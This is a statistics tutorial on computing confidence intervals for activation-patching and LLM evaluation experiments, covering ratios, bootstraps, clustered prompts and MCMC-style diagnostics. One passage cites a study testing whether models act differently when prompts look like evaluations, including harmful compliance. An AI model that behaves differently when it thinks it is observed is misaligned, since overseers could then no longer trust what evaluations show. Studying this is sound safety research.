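| 3 of 50 | −0.6% to 12.6% | 2.1% to 16.2% | 1.3% to 16.5% |
| 25 of 50 | 36.1% to 63.9% | 36.6% to 63.4% | 35.5% to 64.5% |

These intervals assume independent yes-or-no trials, which take some care to count. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), in which researchers inject concepts into a model's activations at chosen positions, reports a Wilson interval for every rate. Most rates in its main comparison pool 180,000 trials (6 settings × 100 concepts × 30 prompts × 10 positions). The unmodified control run has no concept or position to vary, so the study counts only the 180 combinations of setting and prompt. Counting 180,000 trials for the control run would have made its interval about 32 times too narrow.

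Scores that can take fractional values need the ordinary SD. Evan Miller notes that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models applied the formula for yes-or-no scores to these scores too, which tends to make error bars too wide.

### Ratios and small denominators

Researchers often rescale a patching effect so that 0 means no recovery of the model's normal behaviour and 1 means full recovery. Circuit faithfulness has the same form. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

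(circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit),

where each term is a logit difference and the "empty circuit" is the model with every component ablated. Numerator and denominator are both averages over prompts, and both have sampling error.

For prompt i, let yᵢ be the numerator and xᵢ the denominator, and let r be the ratio of the true means. The estimate ȳ/x̄ misses r by exactly

(ȳ − r x̄) / x̄,

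and the top of this fraction is an ordinary average of the values yᵢ − r xᵢ. The delta method puts the estimated ratio in place of r and treats x̄ as fixed, so

standard error of the ratio ≈ SD of (yᵢ − r̂ xᵢ) / (√n × |x̄|).

Suppose that on 200 prompts the denominator has a mean of 3.0 and an SD of 2.0, the numerator has a mean of 1.8 and an SD of 1.6, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. The ratio is 1.8 / 3.0 = 0.60. The values yᵢ − 0.6xᵢ have an SD of 0.96, so the standard error is 0.96 / (14.1 × 3.0) = 0.023. The interval is 0.56 to 0.64. Treating the two as uncorrelated would have roughly doubled the standard error.

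This works because the denominator's mean is 21 standard errors from zero. It can fail when that mean is close to zero relative to its standard error, as Franz (2007) describes in *Ratios*. Fieller's method, the classical alternative, collects every value of r for which ȳ − r x̄ is statistically compatible with zero. In the example, it agrees with the delta method to within 0.001. But if the denominator's mean were 0.2, with a standard error of 0.14, its 95% interval would include zero. The true ratio could then be arbitrarily large, and Fieller's method would return a set with no finite limits. Franz cites a theorem that any method that always produces finite limits, as the delta method and the ordinary bootstrap do, can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence. Reporting only the ratios whose Fieller intervals are finite doesn't help, because the coverage of those intervals can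 also be arbitrarily low.

An average of per-prompt ratios is even more fragile. A single prompt's denominator can be close to zero even when the average denominator is large, which can produce extreme scores like those Miller and colleagues found. If the denominators follow a bell curve, the ratio has no finite mean or variance, so the central limit theorem doesn't apply. Franz describes an extreme case in which the average of any number of ratios is as variable as a single ratio. The researcher can still compute an MCSE from such data, but there is no finite standard error for it to estimate.

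Guarding against division by zero does not prevent this. The scoring code in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) replaces a denominator of exactly 0 with 1, but it leaves a denominator of 0.001 unchanged, which turns a change of 1.5 in the logit difference into a score of 1,500. Asiaee instead clips each prompt's ratio to between 0 and 1, arguing that extreme values may reflect unnatural interventions rather than meaningful effects. Clipping guarantees a finite variance but changes the estimand. A prompt with 130% recovery counts as 100%, while one with 70% still counts as 70%, so scatter around full recovery pulls the average below 100%. On the IOI task, all five circuits that Asiaee tested scored between 0.959 and 0.972, including one with only three heads.

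The ratio of means is safer whenever its denominator is many standard errors from zero. When the denominator is closer to zero, researchers can report the numerator alone, in logits. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the logit difference a natural unit because the residual stream is a sum and each component can add or subtract a fixed amount.

### When to use the bootstrap

The bootstrap uses simulation instead of the formula. The researcher draws 200 prompts with replacement from the 200 in the sample, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the result. After several thousand repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the ends of a 95% interval. If the per-prompt values were saved, the researcher doesn't need to run the model again. For a ratio, each prompt's numerator and denominator must be resampled as a pair.

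The bootstrap adds little for a plain mean, and Evan Miller considers it unnecessary there unless the sampling scheme is complicated. It is more useful for medians, trimmed means, ratios with denominators well away from zero, and any quantity whose standard error is hard to derive. It also helps with skewed data, because the percentile interval can be longer on one side. According to *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014), the percentile interval is better when data are skewed and the t interval is better when n is small, but both tend to be too narrow in small samples. Resampling also can't produce a rare kind of prompt that the original sample missed.

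A bootstrap takes almost no extra work and can reveal how imprecise a score is. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) measures how well a model's activations separate contrasting prompts, in units of σ, and compares the score with thresholds of 2.0σ and 3.5σ. Each score uses 16 pairs of prompts. Resampling the pairs 1,000 times gave intervals with a median width of 3.36σ, more than twice the gap between the thresholds. For 26 of the 42 combinations of model and concept, the interval included the upper threshold, so a different set of 16 pairs might have changed the classification.

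In that study, the estimate for harmful content in one Llama model was 8.37σ, above its own percentile interval of 3.64σ to 7.95σ. The paper attributes this to the estimator picking whichever direction best separates the available pairs, which inflates the score. An estimate outside its own percentile interval is a sign of bias, and the interval does not correct it. Choosing the direction on some pairs and measuring the separation on others would address that cause.

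### Scores that are themselves random

Most patching scores are deterministic once the prompt is fixed. Others involve a second round of sampling, such as random noise added to the input, a randomly chosen counterfactual prompt, random orderings of features in a Shapley calculation, or text the model generates at nonzero temperature. A prompt's true score is then the mean over all possible draws in this second round, and the researcher has only an estimate of it.

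Let B² be the variance of the true scores between prompts and W² the average variance of single inner draws within a prompt. Averaging m independent inner draws reduces the second part to W²/m. Averaging over n prompts then gives

variance of the average = B²/n + W²/(n × m).

Researchers can get an error bar without estimating the two parts separately. Merrick and Taly derived a combined interval for Shapley values when each reference input has its own random set of feature orderings. The noisy attributions already vary for both reasons, so their SD divided by √n covers both. With prompts, the researcher averages the m inner draws for each prompt and applies the usual five steps to the n averages. Pooling all n × m values and dividing their SD by √(n × m) would be a mistake, because draws from the same prompt are not independent.

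The combined interval requires the inner estimate to be right on average, which it won't be if the researcher takes the absolute value of a noisy score. It also requires fresh inner draws for each prompt. If every prompt receives the same ten noise vectors, an unlucky set shifts all the scores together, and the researcher can't detect the shift from the SD or by increasing n. Mean ablation with one random reference set has the same problem. However, two components compared on the same prompt usually should share their noise, because the shared part tends to cancel in the paired difference.

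The split into B² and W² becomes useful for deciding how to spend computing time. For a fixed number of draws in total, one draw on each of many prompts is always at least as good as several draws on fewer prompts, because more prompts shrink the first term, while the second depends only on the total. Repeated draws can pay off only if each new prompt has a cost of its own. If a prompt costs c₀ to set up and each inner draw costs c₁, the best number of draws is about

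m = (W / B) × √(c₀ / c₁).

In patching with random noise, for example, each prompt needs one clean run, and each noise draw needs two more, one corrupted and one patched. With B = 1.1, W = 2.2 and a budget of 6,000 forward passes, the formula gives m = 1.4.

| Noise draws per prompt | Prompts | MCSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 285 | 0.077 |
| 50 | 59 | 0.149 |

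Fifty draws per prompt would give a very accurate score for each of 59 prompts but a poor estimate of the mean. When prompts are scarce, it is better to use more draws per prompt. If the expert effort needed for one prompt is equivalent to the computing needed for 50 noise draws, the best m rises to about 14. If only 100 prompts exist, going from one draw to ten would cut the MCSE from 0.25 to 0.13, but more draws could not bring it below B/√n = 0.11.

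Estimating the two parts requires a pilot with m draws per prompt, where m is at least two. W² is the average of the within-prompt variances, and B² is the variance of the prompt averages minus W²/m. The pilot should cover many prompts, because inner noise can differ greatly between inputs. Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (*Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, 2023) repeatedly explained the same inputs with LIME, which fits a simple model to predictions on randomly altered copies of an input. The distribution of uncertainty across 1,000 inputs had two peaks, one near zero and one well above it.

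Such repeated runs measure only W. They are enough if the claim concerns a fixed set of prompts, but their spread doesn't measure how the result would change with other prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the same criticism of benchmark studies that rerun a model on one set of questions and report the variation as the only error. On real benchmarks, Wang found that the noise from sampling answers typically exceeded the noise from sampling questions in paired comparisons of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 percentage points to be distinguishable in an unpaired comparison and by 8 in a paired one. Combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers lowered the figure to between 2 and 4.

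Evan Miller advises scoring the probability of the correct answer where possible, instead of sampling an answer and marking it right or wrong. This removes the inner noise, so W is zero. Patching studies that record logit differences already avoid this noise. Lowering the temperature to zero also removes it, but changes the quantity being measured and can increase B. In Miller's example, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, each probability becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

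## Counting how many independent prompts there are

The MCSE of 0.078 for the 200 patched prompts assumes that they are independent. Suppose the researcher made them by filling ten templates with twenty names each. Prompts from one template tend to give similar effects, so these 200 carry less information than 200 unrelated prompts would, and the ESS measures how much less.

### From autocorrelation to shared templates

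In MCMC the dependence runs along the chain. Roy (2019), in *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, gives the most common definition:

ESS = n / (1 + 2 × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)),

where ρₖ is the autocorrelation at lag k, the correlation between draws k steps apart. If neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.9 that fades geometrically (0.81, 0.73 and so on), the autocorrelations sum to 9. Ten thousand draws are then worth 10,000 / 19, or about 526.

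The denominator comes from the variance of a sum, which includes the covariance of every pair of draws as well as each draw's own variance. Each draw therefore adds to the total in proportion to 1 plus its correlations with all the others. The factor of 2 appears because a draw in a long chain has one neighbour k steps behind it and another k steps ahead. The same reasoning holds for prompts, except that the correlation between two prompts depends on what they share and not on their distance in the list:

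ESS = n / (1 + a prompt's summed correlations with all other prompts, averaged over prompts).

Prompts from one template share syntax and the positions of key words. Prompts with the same name share that name's tokens, and passages from one document share a topic and an author. Token positions within a prompt share most of their context, so a thousand prompts with a hundred positions each give 100,000 measurements but at most a thousand independent draws. Shuffling the measurements doesn't remove this dependence, but MCMC software would then miss it and report an ESS close to n, because it computes autocorrelations from the order of the values.

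### The design effect

Suppose every template has m prompts. The effect on a prompt is the overall mean, plus a deviation common to its template, plus a remainder specific to the prompt. Two prompts from one template have only the template's deviation in common, so their covariance is the variance of those deviations. Dividing by the total variance gives their correlation, which is the intraclass correlation (ICC). Prompts from different templates are uncorrelated. Each prompt thus has m − 1 partners with a correlation equal to the ICC, and the denominator of the ESS becomes

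design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

With 20 prompts per template and an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The ESS is 200 / 4.8, or about 42, and the MCSE is 1.1 / √41.7 = 0.17 instead of 0.078. The Student's t multiplier also rises from 1.97 to 2.26, because ten templates leave only 9 degrees of freedom for estimating the variation between them. The 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.81, compared with 0.27 to 0.57 under the formula for independent prompts.

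Even a low ICC can produce a large design effect when the groups are large. With 500 prompts per template, an ICC of 0.01 gives a design effect of about 6.

More names help very little. The total variance of 1.21 consists of 0.242 between templates and 0.968 within them, and with k templates

variance of the average = 0.242/k + 0.968/(k × m).

Only the second term shrinks as m grows. With ten templates, the standard error cannot fall below √(0.242/10) ≈ 0.156, and the ESS cannot exceed 10 / 0.2 = 50.

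| Templates × names | Prompts | ESS | MCSE | Half-width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 20 | 200 | 42 | 0.170 | 0.39 |
| 10 × 100 | 1,000 | 48 | 0.159 | 0.36 |
| 10 × 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.156 | 0.35 |
| 50 × 4 | 200 | 125 | 0.098 | 0.20 |
| 200 × 1 | 200 | 200 | 0.078 | 0.15 |

Spreading the same 200 prompts across fifty templates, four per template, improves precision far more than running fifty times as many prompts on the original ten templates.

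To estimate the ICC, the researcher splits the variance as for repeated noise draws, with templates in place of prompts. Here the average variance within templates is 0.968, and the variance of the ten template averages is 0.290. Subtracting 0.968/20 from 0.290 leaves a between-template variance of 0.242, so the ICC is 0.242 / (0.242 + 0.968) = 0.2.

The subtraction can change a conclusion. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the verdicts of language-model judges depend on the wording of the prompt. As a control, it labelled identical prompts as different, so the true dependence was zero. With two calls per prompt and answer order, the uncorrected estimate for one Qwen model was 0.041 and the corrected estimate was −0.005. In a comparison of real prompts, the correction reversed the ranking of two judges.

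An ICC estimated from ten templates is also imprecise. For bell-shaped data, the 95% interval around an estimate of 0.2 runs from about 0.08 to 0.49, which corresponds to an ESS between 79 and 19. The ICC is therefore better suited to planning, and the error bar is better computed directly from the groups.

### Four ways to compute the error bar

The simplest method is to average within groups first.

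1. Average the 20 effects in each template, which leaves ten numbers.
2. Compute their SD, which is 0.54.
3. Divide by √10 to get the MCSE of 0.17.
4. Multiply by 2.26, the value of Student's t for 9 degrees of freedom.

Averaging the results within each template requires no intraclass correlation (ICC) and no assumption about how prompts within a template depend on one another. Where groups are nested, as with tokens inside passages inside books, the researcher should average up to the highest level that was sampled separately, which is the book if the sampling script drew books.

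Cluster-robust standard errors use the individual prompts' values. The researcher subtracts the overall mean from every value, adds up the deviations within each template, and squares the ten totals. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by 200. The ordinary formula squares each deviation separately, so it doesn't account for the tendency of deviations within a template to have the same sign. With the usual small-sample factor of √(10/9), the result for equal groups is again 0.17. For unequal groups the two methods diverge, because averaging template averages weights every template equally, while the cluster-robust method weights every prompt equally. They then estimate different quantities if large groups have unusual effects. On language-model benchmarks, Miller found that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the ordinary ones, which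 corresponds to a design effect above nine. *evalci* cites this result as a reason for building clustering into its software.

Batch means are one of the standard MCMC estimators that Roy reviews. An MCMC user cuts the chain into consecutive batches, long enough for their averages to be nearly independent, and computes a standard error from those averages. For prompts, each batch must consist of whole groups. A researcher with 1,000 documents could form 40 batches of 25 documents and save only the 40 averages, which reduces storage when each value is a large matrix. If each of ten batches instead contained two names from every template, an unusual template would shift all the batches equally, so the standard error would miss the variation between templates and come out at about 0.07.

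The cluster bootstrap works like the ordinary bootstrap, except that it draws whole groups and keeps every prompt in each drawn group. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) uses it for 100 prompts with 100 generated texts each. Each of its 2,000 repetitions draws 100 prompts and keeps all the texts for each drawn prompt. If the analysis uses group labels, a group drawn more than once needs a different label each time, or the software will merge the copies into one group.

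### Every template with every name

So far each template has had its own names. More often, a script fills every template with the same twenty names, so each prompt belongs to two groups at once. Suppose templates account for 20% of the variance, names for 10%, and particular combinations for the remaining 70%. The variance of the average is then

0.242/10 + 0.121/20 + 0.847/200 = 0.0345,

and the standard error is 0.186. Grouping by template alone would give about 0.169, because an unlucky set of names shifts all ten template averages together and leaves no trace in the differences between them.

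*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) tests circular representations of weekdays and months. It computes error bars by dividing the SD by the square root of the number of intervention effects, which is 7 × 7 × 6 = 294 for weekdays and 12 × 12 × 11 = 1,584 for months. It attributes the smaller error bars for months to the larger number of prompts. But the 1,584 effects reuse the same few levels of each factor, so they are unlikely to be independent. The error bars are therefore probably too short if the claim extends to other prompts, and if it covers only these combinations, there is no sampling error to report.

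Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, describes a way to resample both factors:

1. Arrange the values in a table with one row per template and one column per name.
2. Draw ten rows with replacement and, independently, twenty columns with replacement.
3. Keep every cell where a drawn row meets a drawn column. If a template comes up twice and a name three times, their cell counts six times.
4. Average the cells, and repeat the whole procedure several thousand times.

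*Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) cites McCullagh's proof that no resampling method gets the variance of a crossed design exactly right. Owen's method usually overstates it. In the example, it would give a standard error of about 0.197 instead of the correct 0.186, because it counts the variance specific to particular template-name combinations nearly three times. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) finds that a close relative of the method overstates the variance about threefold if combinations are the only source of variation, and about sevenfold with three crossed factors. The method is accurate when most of the variance comes from the templates and names themselves. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the pigeonhole bootstrap is valid for means and for smooth functions of the data, but only in the limit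 of many groups along every factor.

### Too few groups

With three templates, the multiplier from Student's t is 4.30, and with two it is 12.7. These values assume that the template averages roughly follow a bell curve, and two or three templates are too few to check this.

The cluster bootstrap makes no such correction for having few templates. With ten templates, its standard error is too small by a factor of √(9/10), and its percentile interval lacks the t interval's larger multiplier. In the running example, the bootstrap interval would be about 0.10 to 0.74, compared with 0.03 to 0.81 for the t interval.

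Uncertainty is harder to estimate from a few independent prompts when the outcome is rare. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tests whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like an evaluation. It has 20 items with 84 generated answers each. For one effect on harmful compliance, the standard large-sample test gave p = 0.025 and the cluster bootstrap gave p = 0.18. The estimate kept its sign in 99.5% of the resamples, but a few resamples had almost no harmful answers, which made their standard errors unstable. The paper treats 0.025 as its main result because the bootstrap has a known weakness with rare events and few clusters. But the large-sample test also relies on having many clusters, so 20 items provide weaker evidence than 0.025 suggests.

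The wild bootstrap avoids such degenerate resamples by keeping every group each time. To test whether the mean effect is zero, the researcher randomly flips the signs of the ten template averages and counts how often the flipped data give a result at least as extreme as the real one. Ten templates allow 1,024 patterns of signs, but five allow only 32, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value with five templates is 2/32, or about 6%, and the result can never be significant at the 5% level. The test assumes that the template averages would be symmetric around zero if there were no effect. *Wild Bootstrap Inference for Instrumental Variables Regressions with Weak and Few Clusters* (Wang and Zhang, 2021) proves that, for one family of econometric models, a version of this test roughly keeps its stated error rate with a few large groups. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) is a practical guide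 to the wider literature.

Unequal group sizes reduce the count further. If one of ten documents supplies half the passages and the other nine share the rest equally, the squares of the ten documents' shares sum to 0.28. When differences between documents dominate, the ten documents give about as much precision as 1 / 0.28, or 3.6, documents of equal size.

### Repeated runs and new prompts

Running the same prompt again adds no information about other prompts. In a deterministic experiment, every copy gives the same result, so 96 copies of one prompt have an SD of zero, and the usual formula gives an absurd MCSE of zero.

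*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) looks for attention heads that respond to the balance of evidence in a prompt. Each prompt contains 200 symbols, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, and the paper measures how switching from one mix to the other changes the model's preference between two answer words. In three of the four conditions, a fixed rule determines the order of the symbols, for example all Bs first. Each mix has only one possible prompt in these conditions, so the 48 rows used to select heads and the 96 used to evaluate them are repeated runs of that prompt. In the fourth condition, the order is random.

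Their sampling unit is the unique matched pair of high-count and low-count prompts. A hash of the tokens identifies each pair, so exact duplicates count once. They selected eight heads with their method and eight with a simpler ranking, then gave each set a combined score for how well it removes and restores the effect. Their method scored higher by 0.006, 0.030 and 0.031 in the fixed-order conditions and by 0.039 in the random-order condition. Only the last difference has an interval, 0.015 to 0.065, from 1,000 cluster-bootstrap resamples. The table shows a dash for the others, with a note that this does not mean zero uncertainty. The bootstrap did not repeat the head selection, so the interval leaves out any uncertainty from that step.

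Li and colleagues are equally careful with a second task, in which the model reads sixteen short reports and answers whether more of them support one state than its opposite. They ask each question in two directions and keep both versions in one cluster. The behavioural test has 27,648 rows per model, built from eight pairs of opposite states and three sets of sentence templates. They describe this total as the size of the design, not the number of independent observations.

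When a model's answers are random, they vary between repeated runs. Feng and colleagues report one interval for that variation and another for the choice of items. After correction, a Qwen judge's prompt dependence was 0.0125 lower than a Gemma judge's. With the 50 items fixed and only the calls repeated, the interval for the difference (Qwen minus Gemma) was −0.0207 to −0.0044. When the items were resampled, it was −0.0256 to 0.0005. Only the second interval includes zero, so the ranking is fairly secure for those 50 items but not quite for others like them.

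### How much the choice of unit changes

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, a model is given ten labelled tokens and has to name the one where the researchers injected a concept. One experiment combines two runs, with the injection at position i in the first and position j in the second. It takes the outputs of some attention heads that influence whether the model reports a position at all from the first run, and the outputs of others that influence which position it names from the second. The 90 ordered pairs of positions, 100 concepts, 30 prompts and 6 sets of labels make 1,620,000 trials.

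Qwen3-4B named position j in 38.0% of the trials. The Wilson interval, which treats every trial as independent, is 37.9% to 38.1%. The study also reports an interval of 32.3% to 42.6% from a bootstrap that resamples the ten positions i and keeps all nine pairs for each. An interval from 340 independent trials would be about as wide.

The main finding holds under the bootstrap, since the model named position i in only 2.9% of trials (interval 2.2% to 3.7%), but smaller differences do not. Gemma-3-12B named position j in 40.1% of trials and Qwen did so in 38.0%. The Wilson intervals make Gemma's rate look clearly higher, but its bootstrap interval of 31.0% to 47.4% contains all of Qwen's. In a related experiment, the researchers redirected the attention of the second group of heads to a chosen position, and the study reports that this position was the most frequent answer in all three models.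 Gemma named the chosen position in 36.0% of trials (bootstrap interval 30.0% to 40.8%) and answered "none" in 30.8% (25.0% to 38.0%), so the order of those two answers is uncertain.

The study calls its bootstrap intervals deliberately conservative. They are conservative in one respect, because they treat the ten positions as a sample when those are all the positions in the task. But the bootstrap holds the 30 prompts and 100 concepts fixed, although both are samples, so a claim about new prompts would need an interval that resamples the prompts. The 180 control runs without an injection also use only those 30 prompts, each with six sets of labels. Qwen correctly answered "none" in 89.4% of these runs. If its answers to a prompt always agreed across the six sets, the Wilson interval would widen from 84%–93% to about 74%–96%.

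*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) uses data with a similar structure but fewer groups. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Here its task is to identify a secret word that the other model has learned to hint at but never output. Twenty secret words, 100 context prompts and three questions make 6,000 samples for each oracle and method, and the paper computes its main confidence intervals by resampling these samples one at a time.

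The oracles identify some words much more accurately than others. With one method, the Qwen3-8B oracle's accuracy was 83% for "moon", 12% for "rock", and 40.2% overall. Treating the samples as independent gives a 95% interval of 39% to 41%. Computing the interval from the twenty published per-word accuracies gives 31% to 50%. The intraclass correlation is only about 0.18, but with 300 samples per word, the design effect is 54 and the effective sample size is about 110.

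Because the samples share words, prompts and questions, Torrielli and colleagues repeat their comparisons of methods in two ways. One resamples the twenty words with all their samples, and the other, following Owen, resamples words, context prompts and questions together. Across seven comparisons and four oracles, the order of the methods stayed the same in at least 99.8% of resamples by word and at least 98.0% of resamples by all three factors. The ranking is much more stable than the accuracies because the comparisons are paired, meaning every method is tested on the same words. The paper does not give wider intervals for the individual scores, and readers should not apply the published ones to new secret words. With only three questions to resample, the bootstrap also captures only about two-thirds of the variance that comes from them.

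### Templates that somebody chose

A researcher who wrote ten templates to cover active sentences, passive sentences and dialogue did not draw them at random. One could object that an interval of 0.03 to 0.81 then describes the uncertainty from random sampling that never happened.

The objection is correct about the lottery, but it narrows the researcher's claim. If the ten templates are the whole population of interest, differences between them are not sampling error, and only the names contribute to the standard error. The standard error is then √(0.968/200) = 0.070, and the interval is 0.28 to 0.56, slightly narrower than the interval for 200 independent prompts. This interval does not cover an eleventh template, so an author who uses it cannot also claim that the head matters for the task in general.

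For the general claim, the wider interval still assumes that the templates resemble a random sample. How they were chosen suggests whether the interval is too wide or too narrow. Templates chosen to be as different as possible probably vary more than typical ones, which makes the interval too wide, while ten small edits of one sentence vary less and make it too narrow.

The researcher can report both intervals, labeling one as applying to new names in these templates and the other to new templates of a similar kind. These labels can be brief. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tests a classifier that looks for malicious instructions in the inputs of agents that operate a computer. It resamples 20 whole runs, because the steps within a run are not independent, and states that the interval covers only variation between test runs and is conditional on the fixed pool of templates.

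Without assuming anything about randomness, the researcher can also report the average for each template and drop each template in turn to see how far the overall mean moves. If one of ten templates averages 1.40, for example, dropping it might lower the mean from 0.42 to 0.31. Another option is to write or generate several hundred templates and draw fifty of them at random. The standard error then describes an actual random draw, but the population is still only the templates on that list.

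## Checking convergence and deciding when to stop

After 200 prompts, the patching estimate was 0.42 with an MCSE of 0.078, and the researcher has to decide whether to run more. MCMC users have developed many convergence diagnostics to help with this decision, but most detect faults that only a Markov chain can have. On independent prompts, they nearly always show no problem, even when the average is still too imprecise to support the claim.

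### Diagnostics for chains

MCMC users discard a chain's early draws (the burn-in) and check its mixing, or how quickly it moves around the target distribution. Independently sampled prompts need neither step. But if a search makes each new prompt by editing the last one, the prompts form a chain and need the full set of MCMC checks.

Several of the diagnostics that Roy reviews can still show whether the order of a data file matters.

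| Diagnostic | What it computes | What it detects in a chain | Use for prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace plot | Each value against its position | Trends and long flat stretches | Reveals a sorted file |
| Autocorrelation plot | Correlation between draws k steps apart | Slow mixing | Reveals neighbouring prompts that resemble each other |
| Geweke's test | Difference between the averages of the first 10% and last 50%, in standard errors | Drift | Reveals a file that changes from start to end |
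| Heidelberger–Welch test | Whether cumulative sums wander too far, before and after dropping early draws | Drift | Same as Geweke's test |
| Raftery–Lewis method | Burn-in and run length needed to estimate a quantile | Too short a run | Reduces to the sample-size formula for a share |
| Density comparison | Distance between the estimated distributions of two chains | Chains in different regions | Can compare two corpora |

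Corpora often store documents by source, so the first 1,000 lines may all come from one website. Shuffling the whole file before sampling fixes this, leaving no ordering problem for the first four diagnostics to detect.

Passing these tests is weak evidence of convergence, even for a chain. Roy ran a badly tuned chain on a distribution with a mean of 1. After 1,000 draws it passed both Geweke's test and the Heidelberger–Welch test, yet a run of 323,700 draws gave an estimate of 0.778. The tests compare parts of a sample with each other, so they can't detect a region that every part has missed.

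### Running-mean plots

A running-mean plot shows the average of the first n values against n. The line usually swings at first and then levels off, which readers tend to take as a sign that the average has settled. But it levels off whether or not the average is accurate enough, because adding one prompt changes the average by

(new value − current average) / (n + 1),

or typically about SD/n. The error in the average is about SD/√n, which is √n times as large. After 200 prompts with an SD of 1.1, one more prompt moves the line by about 0.006, while the average is typically off by 0.078.

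Longer stretches are misleading too. Between prompt m and prompt n, the line typically moves by SD × √(1/m − 1/n), which is a third of the standard error over the last tenth of the plot. The vertical axis also has to fit the first few averages, which can be off by an SD, so later movements look tiny.

Drawing the confidence interval as a band around the line lets readers compare the line's movements with its likely error.

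### R-hat

Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin introduced R-hat in 1992 to compare several separately started chains. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, give the formula now in general use. For M batches of N prompts each, let W be the average of the within-batch variances, and let B be N times the variance of the batch averages. Then

R-hat = √[ ((N − 1)/N × W + B/N) / W ].

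When chains are stuck in different regions, their averages differ by more than the variation within each chain would explain, and R-hat rises above 1. Many users stop when it falls below 1.1. Vats and Knudson (2018), in *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic*, sampled 100 papers from 2017 that cited the original method, and 43 of them used this cut-off. They also showed why it is too lenient. R-hat is tied to the effective sample size by

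R-hat ≈ √(1 + M/ESS), so ESS ≈ M / (R-hat² − 1).

With four chains, an R-hat of 1.1 corresponds to roughly 20 effective draws and a standard error of 0.22 SDs, while 1.01 corresponds to roughly 200 draws and 0.07 SDs. R-hat measures precision relative to the SD, so multiplying every effect by 100 would leave it unchanged. But a claim about a patching effect usually needs a certain accuracy in logits. With an SD of 1.1 logits, 200 effective draws give an interval of ±0.15 logits, which is enough to show that an effect of 0.42 is positive but not that it is larger than 0.35.

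Vehtari and colleagues recommend an R-hat below 1.01 and an ESS above 400. They chose 400 because it is usually enough to make the MCSE stable. They leave users to judge, from their knowledge of the subject, whether that MCSE is small enough.

R-hat is even less informative for independent prompts. The approximation above leaves out a term of −1/N under the root, which hardly matters when each chain's ESS is far below N. For independent prompts the ESS is M × N, the two terms cancel, and R-hat stays near 1 however few prompts there are. If a researcher divides just 20 independent prompts into four batches of five, R-hat comes out below 1.1 about 85% of the time for bell-shaped data. The formula can also be written as

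R-hat = √(1 + (F − 1)/N), with F = B/W,

where F is the statistic from analysis of variance, a standard test of whether several groups have the same mean.

### Comparing batches from different corpora

R-hat is more useful when the researcher chooses batches that differ. Suppose a researcher patches one head on 500 prompts from each of four corpora. The average effects are 0.20 on encyclopedia articles, 0.35 on news, 0.45 on fiction and 0.68 on forum posts, with an SD of 1.1 within each corpus. R-hat is 1.016, which is below a cut-off of 1.1 even though the averages vary about four times as much as sampling error alone would explain. If the researcher shuffled the 2,000 prompts into four random batches, R-hat would be below 1.002 about 95% of the time.

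Running more prompts would not bring this R-hat down to 1, because the corpora really differ. As the batches grow, R-hat approaches 1/√(1 − ICC), with corpora as the groups, so an ICC of 0.17 would pass a cut-off of 1.1. It is better to report the four averages and state how the overall average weights them. The overall average is 0.42 with equal weights, but it would be 0.58 for a population made up of 70% forum posts and 10% text from each of the other corpora.

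The traditional R-hat can also stay close to 1 when batches have the same mean but different spreads. Vehtari and colleagues found this in a simulation of four chains, one of which had a third of the variance of the others. The same would happen with a head whose effects average zero on both prose and code but are ten times as large on code. To detect such differences, Vehtari and colleagues compute R-hat a second time on each value's distance from the overall median. They also replace the values with their ranks, converted to a bell-curve scale, because a few enormous values can inflate W and hide a shift in one batch.

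No version of R-hat can detect part of a distribution that every batch has missed. Vats and Knudson started five chains in one peak of a distribution with two equal peaks. R-hat met their strict cut-off of 1.0016 after 4,100 draws, before any chain had reached the second peak. Similarly, close agreement between batches from one corpus does not show whether the result would hold on another corpus.

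### When a few prompts dominate

All these checks can look fine when the average depends on a few extreme prompts. In the earlier example, a head's effect is 10 on one prompt in a hundred, and on the rest it is centred on zero with an SD of 0.5. The true mean is 0.10, and the true standard error for 200 prompts is 0.079. But 13% of samples of that size contain none of the rare prompts. In those samples the average is close to zero and the SD is too small, which makes the MCSE only 0.035. The interval is then about ±0.07 and usually excludes the true mean.

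Some distributions have such heavy tails that their variance is infinite. An early version of *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) plots 100 running averages from one such distribution, and the averages still make big jumps after 100,000 draws.

The Pareto shape diagnostic, k-hat, estimates how heavy a distribution's tail is. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) developed it for weighted averages but recommend it for any Monte Carlo estimate.

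1. Take the largest values, either 20% of the sample or 3√n of them, whichever is fewer. For 200 prompts this is 40 values, and for 2,000 it is 134.
2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for the values above a high cut-off. Its shape parameter is k.
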